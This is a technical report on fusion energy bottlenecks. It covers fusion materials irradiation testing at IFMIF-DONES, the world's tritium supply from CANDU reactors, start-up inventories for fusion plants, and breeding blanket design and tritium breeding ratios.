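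The test facility's advantage is that it would run more of the time than DEMO. DEMO's planners expect the plant to be available only 30 percent of the time in its first phase, so its wall would take roughly four to six years to reach 20 dpa. The facility's modest head start is useful only if it opens well before DEMO.

### What fits in 300 cubic centimetres

Three hundred cubic centimetres, a little less than a soft-drink can, would hold at most 54 standard bars for the Charpy impact test, with no room for anything else. Each bar measures 10 by 10 by 55 millimetres. Engineers need about ten bars to find one transition temperature, so a whole campaign with full-size bars would give five transition temperatures, for one steel at five irradiation temperatures or five steels at one.

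The facility will use miniature specimens for this reason. A common miniature Charpy bar measures 3 by 4 by 27 millimetres, and more than 900 of them would fill the same space. In EUROFER97-3, even the 3-millimetre side spans some 600 crystal packets, enough for the specimen to represent the bulk steel. Tensile and fatigue specimens can also be made smaller.

Shrinking a specimen also changes its test result. In a thick bar, the surrounding metal restrains the material at the tip of the notch, which helps a crack to spread. A thin bar deforms more easily, so it appears tougher and has a lower transition temperature. Laboratories correct for this by testing both sizes in unirradiated steel. They could check whether the same correction holds for steel containing a lot of helium only by irradiating large bars as well.

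Temperature matters as much as dose, and the neutrons heat the specimens at up to 2.3 watts per gram. *Overview of IFMIF/EVEDA project and DONES Programme* (Ibarra and Hasegawa, 2025) describes capsules that hold the specimens at a chosen temperature using electric heaters, helium gas for cooling, and liquid sodium to carry heat between specimens. Operators can also change the amount of helium per dpa by adjusting the beam energy.

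Small specimens cannot show how a whole blanket will behave, because a real first wall has welds, cooling channels, armour that expands at a different rate from the steel behind it, and a steep temperature difference from front to back. The facility has room behind the first set of capsules for test units of 40 by 40 by 90 centimetres, in which the team plans to study tritium release, corrosion, and fatigue under neutron bombardment. But fewer neutrons get that far, so the larger units will receive a much lower dose.

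American fusion researchers reached a similar conclusion in *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020). They saw a significant risk in installing a blanket in a pilot plant without first irradiating whole components. ITER will irradiate test blanket modules at low doses, and they found that the United States also needed a way to irradiate whole components at high doses.

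### Forty years from Hanford to Granada

In the late 1970s, American engineers designed the Fusion Materials Irradiation Test facility (FMIT), which would have fired a 35 MeV beam of deuterons at lithium, for the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state. The Department of Energy cancelled it in the mid-1980s. An international team then published a conceptual design in 1996 for the International Fusion Materials Irradiation Facility (IFMIF), with two 125-milliamp beams. A cheaper version followed in 2000, and *Concept of Staged Approach for International Fusion Materials Irradiation Facility* proposed building the facility in steps.

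No government built IFMIF either, but in 2007 the European Union and Japan began a joint programme to design it in detail and test its hardest parts. According to ITER's *Breaking ground at IFMIF-DONES*, the programme built three prototypes: a specimen module in Karlsruhe, a lithium loop in Oarai and an accelerator in Rokkasho. Work on the smaller, single-beam DONES began in 2015.

About ten years ago, the team used the lithium loop to show that the flow stays stable, but it still has to show that it can keep the lithium clean. The accelerator has been harder. It produced its first deuteron beam in March 2019, at 5 MeV. By June 2024 it could deliver about 119 milliamps, close to the full current, but only for about a minute, in pulses that took up 8.75 percent of that time. The couplers that feed radio power into the accelerating cavity overheated when the team pushed further. Ibarra and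 Hasegawa expect the next section, which raises the energy to 9 MeV, to be ready for beam in 2027. IFMIF-DONES needs the full current continuously, at 40 MeV, for 255 days a year.

Construction of IFMIF-DONES officially began on 16 March 2023, but for three years it consisted mainly of auxiliary buildings and design work. Funding for the rest came in 2025. Fusion for Energy's *European Union to invest 202 million EUR to IFMIF-DONES* (2025) gives the EU's share as about a quarter of the cost, with 55 percent from Spain and about 5 percent each from Croatia and Japan. Italy had committed to join but had not yet fixed its share. According to World Nuclear News' *EU provides funding for fusion materials testing facility*, the EU money was conditional on Spain securing the remaining funds and on a legal framework for the partnership.

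In January 2026 a group of three builders led by Ferrovial won a 174-million-euro contract to design and build the main buildings. They first met the project team on 5 March, according to IFMIF-DONES's *Green light for the design and construction Framework Agreement* (2026). Work on the main building started in August. In September the builders were still preparing the ground and expected to start on the structure about two months later. The programme's steering committee reviewed the project on 19 October, and Europa Press' *DONES actualiza el acceso a nuevos observadores al proyecto de materiales* reported that the August start was on schedule.

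Estimates of the opening date differ. Ferrovial says the facility will begin operating at the end of 2029, according to Europa Press' *Ferrovial, FCC y Añil levantarán un centro de fusión nuclear en Granada*. The consortium's interim director, Moisés Weber, says only that the building should be ready by then to receive the final components, in Europa Press' *El Ayuntamiento de Escúzar (Granada) concede licencia de obras para el edificio*. After that, the partners must install and commission the accelerator and the lithium loop. Fusion for Energy's *DONES Programme collaboration takes shape*, from 2024, says the facility could be operational by 2034, which is more believable. The first samples irradiated to 20 dpa would then come out around the end of 2036 and still need months of testing in hot cells.

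The cost is also easy to understate by counting only construction. The EU's 202 million euros covers 25 percent of construction and commissioning, which puts that total at about 800 million, while the January report gives up to 700 million for construction alone. Running the facility costs far more. A study by the Spanish science-industry association INEUSTAR, which Granada es Noticia's *IFMIF-DONES ya genera hasta 52 millones de euros de actividad* summarised in September 2026, put the remaining investment over the facility's whole life cycle at 2.6 to 3.3 billion euros. The provincial government commissioned the study to show the project's benefits to local firms, so the government had little reason to keep the figure low.

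### Substitutes for fusion neutrons

Until the facility opens, researchers combine methods that each reproduce part of the damage. Royce's *Materials for Fusion*, a summary of the British materials roadmap, says that no facility fully mimics the fusion environment, so materials cannot be qualified in the traditional way.

| Method | Helium per dpa, compared with a fusion wall | What it can damage |
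|---|---|---|
| Fission reactor, ordinary steel | far too little | full-size test bars |
| Fission reactor, doped steel | adjustable | full-size test bars |
| Ion beams | adjustable with a second beam | a layer a few micrometres deep |
| Spallation source | several times too much | small test bars |
| IFMIF-DONES | about right | small test bars |
| Fusion-driven source | right | whole components |

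Fission reactors supply most of the existing data, including the BOR-60 results on RAFM steel, but they produce only a small fraction of the helium that a fusion reactor would. One remedy is to add to the steel an element such as boron-10, which splits into helium and lithium when it absorbs a slow neutron. About 43 parts per million of boron-10 by weight is enough to produce the 240 appm of helium that DEMO's first blankets would accumulate.

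Boron-10 burns up quickly. In a slow-neutron flux of 10¹⁴ per square centimetre per second, half of it is gone in three weeks, so the steel gets its helium at the start and its displacements over the following years. Boron also gathers at grain boundaries, where helium does the most harm. Nickel produces helium more slowly, because nickel-58 must first capture one neutron to become nickel-59, which then reacts with a second to make helium. But nickel also changes how the steel hardens. Experimenters can partly separate this effect from that of helium by comparing steel doped with nickel-58 and steel doped with nickel-60, which is chemically identical but makes far less helium.

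Ion beams are much faster. An accelerator that fires iron ions into steel can easily produce a thousandth of a dpa per second, so 100 dpa takes little more than a day, compared with five years or more at full power in a fusion wall. *HEP High Power Targetry Roadmap* (2025), a plan for testing targets in particle physics, recommends low-energy ions partly because they leave the sample non-radioactive, so people can handle it without a hot cell. A second beam can add helium at the same time. However, the ions stop within a few micrometres, which in EUROFER97-3 is less than the width of one crystal packet and too thin for a Charpy test. Defects also have less time to move and heal when damage builds up more than a thousand times faster than in a fusion wall. Experimenters raise the temperature to compensate, but they have to estimate by how much.

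Spallation sources fire high-energy protons at a heavy metal and knock neutrons out of its nuclei. The protons and some of these neutrons have energies of hundreds of MeV, enough to break up nuclei in steel samples. Samples in the proton beam therefore collect too much helium, along with elements that a fusion wall would hardly contain. They are useful for studying the effects of high helium levels but poor for predicting when a wall will fail.

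Computer models are meant to combine these partial results. A model can take data on cascades from fission reactors and on helium behaviour from ion beams, and predict their combined effect. No experiment has yet measured that effect in bulk steel, so nobody knows how far to trust the prediction. Even a few well-controlled IFMIF-DONES samples might be valuable to modellers, because they would show which of the cheaper methods can be trusted.

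Fusion reactions could also supply the neutrons, even in a machine that produces no net power. Small deuterium-tritium generators already do this, but *The Value and Cost of Fusion Neutrons* (2026) estimates that their neutrons cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars each or more. At that price, the neutrons that IFMIF-DONES is expected to make in one year would cost over 200 billion dollars.

A volumetric neutron source, a fusion machine built to irradiate large components, would be about a million times cheaper per neutron, but it would give at most about 10¹⁴ fast neutrons per square centimetre per second, well short of the flux at a power plant's wall. The American community plan lists several candidates besides a tokamak: a gas dynamic trap (a straight magnetic bottle that leaks at the ends), a Z-pinch (a current that squeezes a column of plasma), and a beam fired at a fusion-fuel target. It calls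 their feasibility uncertain and recommends studying the requirements first. Any of them would need its own tritium and its own wall, so a volumetric source would reduce the circular problem but not quite remove it.

### Building first and learning from replaceable parts

Alternatively, a fusion plant could start operating before the data are complete. Its blanket has to be replaced every few years anyway, so engineers could begin with one they trust up to a modest neutron dose, monitor how it ages, and install a better one later.

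Surrey, Porton and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Risk and Accelerating Delivery of a Neutron Source for Fusion Materials*, gave this idea a basis in safety regulation by arguing that DEMO's safety case need not depend on proof that the wall survives its full life. The designers could adopt defence in depth (several independent barriers, so that no single failure releases anything dangerous) and inspect components regularly. A test source would then only have to supply data at lower doses. They proposed FAFNIR, a simpler accelerator that could be running sooner but was not meant to replace IFMIF. *FAFNIR* (2014) describes it as an intermediate step for weeding out bad materials early and supporting modellers, at a time when IFMIF's delays were already affecting DEMO's design.

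The fission industry has long done something similar. Operators hang capsules of vessel steel inside the reactor, slightly closer to the core than the vessel wall, so the samples age faster than the wall. They take the capsules out at intervals and test the steel.

The missing data may not matter much for the first blanket in Europe's planned DEMO reactor. *Developing Structural, High-heat flux and Plasma Facing Materials for a near-term DEMO* divides the plant's life into two phases, with a "starter" blanket designed for about 20 dpa in the first and a successor that could use a different design and even different materials. At 20 dpa, even the steel nearest the plasma would stay well below the helium level at which it starts to break differently, and fission tests have already covered that displacement dose.

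Timing strengthens the case. In December 2026 the European Commission published a fusion strategy that includes a magnetic fusion pilot plant (*First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition*, 2026). Interested member states would pay for the plant, a test platform that would run alongside ITER. The aim is to have it operating by the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026), so its designers will have to choose their steel without data from IFMIF-DONES unless that facility opens early. The Fusion Industry Association, which represents private developers, welcomed the strategy but wants any new public facility to be justified by its value to companies. Materials test results that arrive in 2037 are of limited value to a company that hopes to sell power before then.

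Those who want data first can reply that a power plant is a poor place to run experiments. Each part of a blanket is exposed to its own mix of dose, temperature and stress, and nobody can vary one while holding the others constant. A specimen that cracks too early in IFMIF-DONES provides data, but a blanket that cracks too early may also leak coolant into the vacuum vessel and stop the plant for months while robots replace it. Defence in depth would protect the public, but the owner would still lose income. Each round of learning would also take years, because at DEMO's planned availability the starter blanket would need about four to six years to reach 20 dpa.

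A plant cannot replace everything. Under the European review, the blanket's materials can change between the two phases, but the coolants must stay the same. DEMO's designers have to choose the coolant, which largely determines how hot the steel runs, before they have any fusion data. If they chose water, and helium formed in the steel then turned out to raise its lower temperature limit, the second blanket would still have to use water.

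Some compact designs take an even larger risk on an untested part. Yinsen's vanadium vessel, for example, has to last twenty years behind only a thin tungsten wall. Building without waiting for test data makes sense for DEMO's starter blanket because the blanket receives a low dose and is later removed. A vessel that has to last as long as the plant has neither advantage, so test data would help its designers far more than it would help DEMO's with a first blanket.

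## Where the first plants will get their tritium

A breeding blanket makes tritium only when fusion neutrons hit it, so every new plant needs a first load from elsewhere, called the start-up inventory. Nearly all the tritium a civilian buyer could get today comes from CANDU reactors, a Canadian family of fission reactors, and most of it is stored in Ontario.

### How CANDU reactors make tritium

Most fission reactors slow their neutrons down so the uranium absorbs them more readily. CANDUs do this with heavy water, in which nearly all the hydrogen is deuterium. Occasionally a deuterium nucleus captures a neutron and becomes tritium. Ordinary water-cooled reactors also make tritium this way, but far less, because only about one in 7,000 hydrogen atoms in their water is deuterium.

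*Tritium supply and use* (Pearson, Antoniazzi and Nuttall, 2018) gives 130 grams a year for a typical CANDU. Rutkowski and colleagues' figure of 130 grams per gigawatt may be this per-reactor estimate mislabeled, since a typical CANDU has a capacity below one gigawatt. Coleman and Kovari's 2018 forecast, *Global Supply of Tritium for Fusion R&D from Heavy Water Reactors*, uses 228 grams per gigawatt of electricity per full-power year. At that rate, fueling one gigawatt of fusion would take about 250 gigawatts of CANDUs, not 430. Only 30 CANDUs operate worldwide, according to CityNews' *Canada looks to build up to 10 new nuclear reactors* (2026).

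Operators remove tritium from the water because it adds to workers' radiation doses and because their licences limit it. Ontario's reactors send their heavy water to a plant at the Darlington nuclear station (Sood, Sissingh and Kveton, 1985). The process has two steps (IRID). First, steam from the heavy water passes over a catalyst with hydrogen gas that contains little tritium, and some of the tritium moves from the steam into the gas. The plant then liquefies the gas by cooling it to about −250 °C and distils it. Molecules that contain tritium boil at a slightly higher temperature, so they collect at the bottom of the column. Darlington bonds the tritium to titanium and stores it as a solid in containers that hold up to 52 grams each.

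Pearson and colleagues put Darlington's output from 1989 to 2011 at 42.5 kilograms, or about 1.9 kilograms a year. A similar plant at Wolsong in South Korea extracts about 0.8 kilograms a year.

### Why the stock does not keep growing

Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a stockpile loses about 5.5 percent of its tritium each year. Without new supply, 25 kilograms would shrink by about 1.4 kilograms in the first year, and only about 8 kilograms would remain after 20 years.

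A larger tritium stock loses more to decay each year, so a steady supply can only build it up to a limit. That limit is the yearly supply divided by the decay rate, or about 34 kilograms for Darlington's 1.9 kilograms a year. Of the 42.5 kilograms extracted by 2011, about 18 would have decayed by then even if Ontario had sold none.

Operators do not publish how much tritium they produce, and estimates of the current stock differ. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, gives about 20 kilograms. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy gives 25 for 2024, and *Science of Nuclear Fusion* about 30. The highest figures come from Canadian Nuclear Laboratories (CNL), which packages Ontario's tritium for customers. Its slides for a 2025 workshop show about 30 kilograms at Darlington and 8 at Wolsong, apparently as stocks.

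### How much a plant needs to start

Most tritium that enters a plasma leaves unburned. Tritium burn efficiency is the rate at which the plasma burns tritium divided by the rate at which the plant injects it. *Tritium-Lean Fusion Power Plants with Asymmetric Deuterium-Tritium Transport and Pumping* (Parisi, Meschini and colleagues, 2024) cites a projection of 0.36 percent for ITER, while Nuclear Engineering International gives about 1 percent.

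The unburned tritium is not lost. Pumps draw it out along with the helium, and a processing plant removes the impurities, separates the hydrogen isotopes and returns the tritium to the fuelling system. This takes hours, during which fresh tritium has to feed the plasma. The plant must therefore own enough tritium to fill the whole loop:

start-up inventory = (tritium burned per day ÷ burn efficiency) × processing time in days.

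A plant with 500 megawatts of fusion power burns 28 kilograms of tritium per full-power year, or about 77 grams a day. At a burn efficiency of 2 percent, it must inject about 3.8 kilograms every day. The processing loop holds 0.64 kilograms at any moment if processing takes four hours, and the full 3.8 kilograms if it takes 24.

| Burn efficiency | Tritium injected per day (kg) | In the loop, 4-hour processing (kg) | In the loop, 24-hour processing (kg) |
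|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% (projected for ITER) | 21 | 3.6 | 21 |
| 2% | 3.8 | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

If a 500-megawatt plant had ITER's burn efficiency and took a day to process its tritium, it would tie up about as much tritium as the lowest estimate of the world's civilian stock.

The formula agrees with more detailed work. In *Tritium resources available for fusion reactors in the long term*, Kovari, Coleman and colleagues modelled a demonstration plant with about 2,400 megawatts of fusion power, 2 percent burn efficiency and tritium spending five hours in the fuelling loop. They arrived at 3.9 kilograms, using assumptions they describe as optimistic. The formula gives 3.8 kilograms for the fuelling loop, and tritium on its way out of the blanket adds another 0.05.

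The operators of a real plant would also want a tritium reserve. If a distillation column fails, they must either shut the plasma down or feed it from storage, and at 2 percent burn efficiency a 500-megawatt plant needs 160 grams for each hour of full fuelling. The reserve can easily hold more tritium than the loop. Pearson and colleagues cite an estimate of about 8 kilograms in total for a 2.4-gigawatt plant with 5 percent burn efficiency and one-hour processing. The loop would hold only 0.3 kilograms of that, and a full day's reserve would account for nearly all the rest.

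Some tritium also soaks into the armour, steel and pipework and stays there, at least for a while, so the plant needs extra tritium to cover this until its own breeding catches up. Kovari and colleagues assumed that no tritium is trapped, but warned that researchers may have overlooked some major cause of retention. They want experiments on how hydrogen dissolves in and passes through the relevant materials, including radiation-damaged ones.

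At the low end, Cohen and colleagues calculated about 0.43 grams per megawatt for the Yinsen design, which comes to 55 grams at 130 megawatts and 204 grams at 480. That is a third of what the formula gives for 2 percent burn efficiency and four hours of processing, so their model must have a higher efficiency, faster processing or both. The result depended most on how much tritium the isotope separation system holds and how long recycling takes.

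Coleman and Kovari found published estimates of the tritium needed to start a plant of about 2 gigawatts ranging from under 1 kilogram to almost 20 kilograms. In their paper with colleagues, they call the low end of that range implausible. Pearson and colleagues cite up to 50 kilograms for a plant built with little technical progress.

### What ITER will leave

ITER will breed almost no tritium, so it must buy all the tritium it uses. Coleman and Kovari had an unofficial estimate of 12.3 kilograms over the machine's life, Pearson and colleagues used about 18, and CNL's slides give 10 to 15. Evans, in *The fusion industry must rise to its tritium challenge*, recalls that ITER said in March 2023 that its experiments would use all the tritium available in the world, though he suspects this may be exaggerated.

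Coleman and Kovari then estimated how much tritium would be left in 2055, the year they assumed a demonstration plant would need its first load. They counted the stocks of Canada, South Korea and Romania, and subtracted decay, commercial sales and ITER's purchases. Their estimate depends mainly on how many old CANDU reactors are refurbished, which adds about 25 years to a reactor's life.

| Scenario | Further refurbishments assumed | Left in 2055 (kg) | Left if another fusion machine buys 5 kg first (kg) |
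|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | one in Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | six in Canada, one in South Korea, two in Romania | 14.3 | 12 |
| Optimistic | all that Canada plans, three in South Korea, all in Romania plus two new reactors there | 27.7 | 25.4 |

Their best-known figure, 7.4 kilograms, is Ontario's share in the moderate scenario. It applies to a buyer who can get tritium only from Ontario. South Korea might keep its stock for its own fusion programme, and Romania had no extraction plant when they wrote.

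Pearson and colleagues built a separate model and found 12.2 to 27.6 kilograms left for a demonstration plant in 2054, very close to the moderate and optimistic scenarios. They were more hopeful about these figures because they were considering compact reactors, which private companies want to build in the 2020s and 2030s, before ITER needs much tritium. They assumed that three such companies would together use about 3.4 kilograms, with 0.5 kilograms spread over five years of research and then 0.475 kilograms a year for six years of full-scale tests.

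Tritium decays, so a kilogram that nobody uses in 2030 shrinks to about 250 grams by 2055, and a company that buys it early takes little from a later plant. In the model, purchases for compact machines and two government plants in China and South Korea total about 8 kilograms before 2040, but they lower the stock in 2054 by only about 3 kilograms.

The 3.4 kilogram estimate is the weak point because it rests partly on personal communication with staff at Tokamak Energy, one of the companies concerned, which also part-funded other research by Pearson. It also assumes that the tests start on time. By the formula above, a compact 500-megawatt machine could need a few hundred grams of tritium or more than 20 kilograms, and nobody has yet run a plasma that would show which. The CANDU stock could start a dozen plants or more if burn efficiency turns out near 5 percent and processing takes a few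 hours, but it might not be enough for two if burn efficiency is 0.36 percent.

### What has changed since 2018

Both forecasts had ITER begin its main tritium operations in 2035 or 2036. According to *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, ITER now plans its first tritium fill for 2039. A delay leaves less tritium for a plant in 2055, because less of what ITER buys would have decayed by then if it had stayed in the stock. Coleman and Kovari calculated that ITER's purchases reduce the 2055 stock by 5.47 kilograms if it starts in 2036 and by 7.25 if it starts five years later. A three-year delay therefore removes about 1 more kilogram, which lowers the 7.4 kilograms from Ontario to about 6.4.

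Pearson and colleagues ran a case with ITER at 2040 and the demonstration plant at 2057, which is now the closest of their cases to the real schedule. It leaves 7.6 to 22 kilograms of tritium. The delay helps compact machines, which get four more years before ITER starts buying in bulk. But CNL's slides now list other fusion demonstrations needing 1 to 5 kilograms each from 2035 onwards, so much of the private demand may coincide with ITER's.

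Reactor refurbishment affects the tritium supply more than ITER's schedule does. In Kovari and colleagues' version of the forecast, Ontario alone could supply 8.1 kilograms in 2055 if some planned refurbishments went ahead and 16 if all did, though about 1.5 kilograms of the difference comes from the higher figure's assumption of lower sales. Canada has since committed to refurbishing many of its CANDU reactors so that they can run until the 2070s, as Science|Business reports, and Romania has signed a $200 million contract for a tritium extraction plant. The pessimistic scenario now looks unlikely, at least for Canada.

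New reactors will help the first plants less. Canada's June 2026 strategy calls for up to ten new reactors over 15 years, but construction of the first two only has to start by 2035, and CANDU is competing with another design for the orders. Suppiah (2025), in *Canadian and International Fusion Fuel Cycle Capabilities supporting Global Fusion Energy Developments*, expects a planned 1,000-megawatt CANDU model to relieve the shortage only partly, and only in the second half of the century. He estimates that 30 to 40 kilograms of tritium could be available worldwide over the next three decades, and expects the stock to shrink once ITER starts using it. RSIS is more pessimistic and expects Canadian output to fall as smaller light-water reactors replace old CANDUs.

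Stored tritium is also hard to deliver. Pearson and colleagues point out that Darlington's titanium containers were not designed for easy unloading. The tritium comes out only at around 600 °C, after which the container is radioactive waste. In 2018 the only approved package for shipping tritium abroad from Canada held about 5 grams, so 7.4 kilograms would have taken nearly 1,500 shipments, though ITER had commissioned a larger package. Governments may also refuse to export tritium. The *Fusion Supply Chain Report* (2025) from SCSP, an American think tank, advises the United States to protect its access to Canadian tritium for starting its own plants.

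### Starting with little or no tritium

In theory a plant could make its own first load of tritium. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce tritium directly about half the time. Otherwise they produce helium-3 and a neutron, and the neutron can breed tritium in the blanket. The operators would start with deuterium and raise the share of tritium as it accumulated.

Kovari and colleagues calculated how long their 2,400-megawatt plant would take to reach the normal half-and-half fuel mixture. Starting with 61 grams of tritium, enough for 1 percent of the fuel, it would take 6.8 years. Starting with 830 grams, enough for 10 percent, it would take 3.8 years. During those years the plant would sell no electricity, and interest on its 30-billion-dollar cost would be 1.5 billion dollars a year. Starting at 10 percent instead of 50 percent saves about 3 kilograms of tritium, at a cost of about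 2 billion dollars per kilogram.

Pearson and colleagues are more favourable to this method. They cite studies in which the build-up takes months, and they argue that operators will have to raise the power gradually anyway while they commission the plant. They add that the price of tritium doesn't matter if there is none to buy. Much of the disagreement probably comes from assumptions about how much of the time the plant runs. Kovari and colleagues assumed 30 percent, which DEMO's planners also expect in its first phase. A plant that ran 90 percent of the time would need roughly a third as long, but that much running time would be optimistic for the first plant of its kind. The method also works only if the blanket already breeds more tritium than the plasma burns, and no one has yet demonstrated such a blanket.

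### Burning a larger share

A plant can also run permanently on less tritium than deuterium. The fusion rate is proportional to the product of the two densities, so at a fixed total density and temperature, cutting tritium from 50 to 25 percent of the fuel lowers the power by a quarter. But each tritium nucleus becomes 50 percent more likely to fuse because it has more deuterium around it. The drop in power was larger in Kovari and colleagues' plasma simulations, almost 40 percent, presumably in part because a plasma producing less fusion power also heats itself less.

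Parisi and colleagues looked for a way to avoid the loss of power. In their model of a 481-megawatt plant like ARC, deuterium leaks out of the plasma five times as readily as tritium, and the exhaust pumps remove tritium five times as fast as deuterium. Burn efficiency then rises from 2.6 to 29 percent at the same power, and the tritium injected falls from about 2.9 kilograms a day to 0.26.

They assumed both asymmetries and worked out what would follow. They acknowledge that experiments on whether the two isotopes leak at different rates are far from definitive. Some pumping methods even favour deuterium because it is lighter, so they propose either separating the isotopes in the exhaust and injecting deuterium back, or spinning a partly ionised gas in a centrifuge. Neither is an established way to pump a tokamak.

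### Processing it faster

Processing can be shortened without new plasma physics. Much of the delay comes from isotope separation, which a plant can skip for part of the exhaust by sending the mixed deuterium and tritium straight back to the fuelling system. However, operators also puff gas into the chamber, and if that gas is mostly deuterium, the recycled mixture contains too little tritium for the core. *On the Relationship Between Plasma and Tritium Fuel Cycle Through Matter Injection* (2026) finds that correcting this takes an extra 50 to 150 grams of tritium, or 2.5 to 5 percent of the start-up inventory, when the puffed gas is 90 percent deuterium, and a negligible amount when it is 75 percent deuterium. Recycling more of the exhaust directly saves more tritium than the correction requires, so it is generally worth doing as much as possible.

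Engineers can test this equipment without a fusion plasma. CNL and the Japanese company Kyoto Fusioneering are developing UNITY-2, a complete fuel loop that will hold up to 30 grams of tritium. A larger loop, H3AT at Culham in England, should be fully commissioned in 2030, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *UKAEA-Eni Tritium Loop Facility expands international partnership*. UNITY-2's 30 grams is about a twentieth of what the loop in the 500-megawatt example holds if 2 percent of the tritium burns and processing takes four hours, so the facility's operators will have to show that their results scale up.

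### Making more

Fission reactors could also make tritium on purpose. CANDUs already use metal rods to adjust the reaction, and Kovari and colleagues estimate that rods containing lithium would yield 0.13 kilograms a year per reactor, as much as the heavy water does. Dissolving lithium-6 in the heavy water would add about 0.05 kilograms. The United States makes tritium for nuclear weapons by irradiating lithium rods in an ordinary power reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee. When Kovari and colleagues wrote, the reactor was producing about 0.45 kilograms a year, and its operator had permission to increase this to 1.2 kilograms. The American government once estimated that a particle accelerator making 1.5 kilograms a year for 40 years would cost 7.5 billion dollars in total.

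| Way of getting tritium | Approximate cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Buying from Ontario | $25–30 million |
| Lithium rods in a power reactor | $40–60 million (1999 dollars) |
| Purpose-built accelerator | $125 million (1999 dollars) |
| Starting the plant at 10 percent tritium | $2 billion per kilogram saved |

Money is not the main obstacle. Even the accelerator is far cheaper than a slow start, and at Ontario's price 4 kilograms of tritium would cost about 120 million dollars, less than half a percent of the cost of Kovari and colleagues' plant. Watts Bar belongs to the government, and its operator has a legal duty to serve national security, but a private operator would have to persuade its regulator to approve changes that don't help produce electricity. Kovari and colleagues expect regulators to be extremely reluctant, since the changes might also raise workers' radiation doses. They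 also worry that tritium could be stolen or diverted for weapons, because a nuclear bomb boosted with tritium contains 4 grams of it or less.

India's heavy-water reactors could provide almost 7 kilograms of tritium by 2055, but India has no commercial extraction plant and has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pearson and colleagues estimate that building the plant would take seven to ten years. Licensing lithium rods elsewhere would probably also take years. Anyone who wants tritium in 2055 must therefore order it by the mid-2040s. On ITER's present schedule, that is only a few years after its first tritium fill, and so after the first good measurements of how much tritium a large burning plasma wastes.

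## The breeding blanket and the tritium balance

A fusion plant's start-up supply of tritium shrinks for only the first few days. In a simple example by Meschini and colleagues, with a burn efficiency of 1 percent and new tritium taking a day to leave the blanket, the supply stops shrinking after 2.7 days. From then on, the plant depends on its tritium breeding ratio (TBR), the number of tritium atoms the blanket makes for each one the plasma burns. Nobody has measured a ratio of one or more in any blanket, so designers rely on simulations.

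### Two reactions with lithium

About 7.5 percent of natural lithium is lithium-6 and the rest is lithium-7. Neutrons can make tritium from either:

lithium-6 + neutron → helium + tritium + 4.8 MeV

lithium-7 + neutron → helium + tritium + neutron − 2.5 MeV

Lithium-6 reacts with neutrons of any energy, but far more readily with slow ones. Its cross-section is a few hundredths of a barn for a 14 MeV neutron and about 940 barns for one that has slowed to room temperature. The lithium-7 reaction absorbs energy, so it needs a neutron of at least 2.8 MeV. It also releases a slower neutron, which can make a second tritium atom from lithium-6.

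One neutron per fusion is still too few to replace the tritium burned. For example, 100 fusions burn 100 tritium atoms and release 100 neutrons. If 10 neutrons escape through openings in the blanket, and steel and coolant absorb 9 of the other 90, the remaining 81 make 81 tritium atoms from lithium-6, almost a fifth too few. To make 105 tritium atoms, the blanket would have to turn each neutron that enters it into about 1.3 neutrons.

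Lithium-7 provides some of the increase, and most designs get the rest from beryllium or lead. A beryllium nucleus struck by a neutron of at least about 2 MeV can break into two helium nuclei and two neutrons. Lead can also release two neutrons, but only if the incoming neutron has at least about 7 MeV. Lead therefore has to be close to the plasma, where the neutrons are still fast.

### Where neutrons go missing

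Neutrons have to cross the first wall before they reach any lithium. *ARC* (2014), the original design for the compact tokamak, found the tritium breeding ratio extremely sensitive to the type and amount of material between the plasma and the blanket. The target was at least 1.1, to allow for errors in the nuclear data and the limits of a two-dimensional simulation. Early versions with a single-walled vacuum vessel could not both reach 1.1 and be strong enough. The final version has two walls with molten salt flowing between them.

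*Conceptual design study for heat exhaust management in the ARC fusion pilot* (2018) describes a revised design in which the salt between the walls breeds about 26 percent of the tritium, because the neutrons there are still fast and plentiful. The revision also added two long divertor legs, which took space from the main salt tank. The tritium breeding ratio fell to 1.08, even with a centimetre of beryllium to multiply neutrons.

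The designers give that ratio an uncertainty of 0.004, which probably reflects only the random scatter from simulating a limited number of neutrons, not errors in the nuclear data or parts that the model leaves out.

Steel walls lower the tritium breeding ratio more than divertors do. Sawan and Abdou calculated that adding 4 centimetres of steel to a first wall 0.4 centimetres thick lowers the ratio by about 16 percent. Coolant, electrical insulation and openings for plasma control lower it further. An early design should therefore have a ratio well above the target. *Breeder blanket and tritium fuel cycle feasibility of the Infinity Two*, a study of a planned pilot plant, gives a ratio of 1.30 from a model that treats the materials in each region as a uniform mixture. The designers regard the excess over the target as a margin for the engineering detail they have yet to add.

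### How much breeding is enough

Engineers compare two figures. The required TBR is the lowest ratio at which a plant can fuel itself, replace its losses and save a start-up load for another plant within a chosen period, called the doubling time. The achievable TBR is the highest ratio its blanket can deliver with all the walls and gaps included. The required TBR follows from a simple balance:

required TBR = 1 + (tritium lost per year + tritium saved per year) ÷ tritium burned per year.

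If a 500-megawatt plant burns 28 kilograms of tritium a year and loses none to decay or leaks, a TBR of 1.05 gives a surplus of 1.4 kilograms a year. At that rate, the plant takes about 1.4 years to accumulate a second 2-kilogram start-up load. With a TBR of 1.02, the surplus is 0.56 kilograms a year, and the second load takes about 3.6 years.

Decay delays the second load more at the lower breeding ratio. The plant's own 2 kilograms and the growing second load both shrink by about 5.5 percent a year, so the second load takes 1.6 years at a ratio of 1.05 and about 5.2 years at 1.02. If the same plant ran only 30 percent of the time, it would burn 8.4 kilograms a year. The second load would then take about eight years at 1.05, but at 1.02 it would never be complete, because decay would cancel the surplus once the total stock reached about 3 kilograms.

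*Physics and technology considerations for the deuterium–tritium fuel cycle*, the 2021 review by Abdou and colleagues, reaches similar conclusions with a full model. A plant available less than 10 percent of the time could not produce enough tritium to sustain itself at any burn efficiency. A plant available more than 30 percent of the time might do so with a burn efficiency of 1 to 2 percent. Abdou and colleagues are reasonably confident only in plants with more than 50 percent availability and a burn efficiency above 2 percent. They worry most about the first test machines, which they expect to be idle much of the time.

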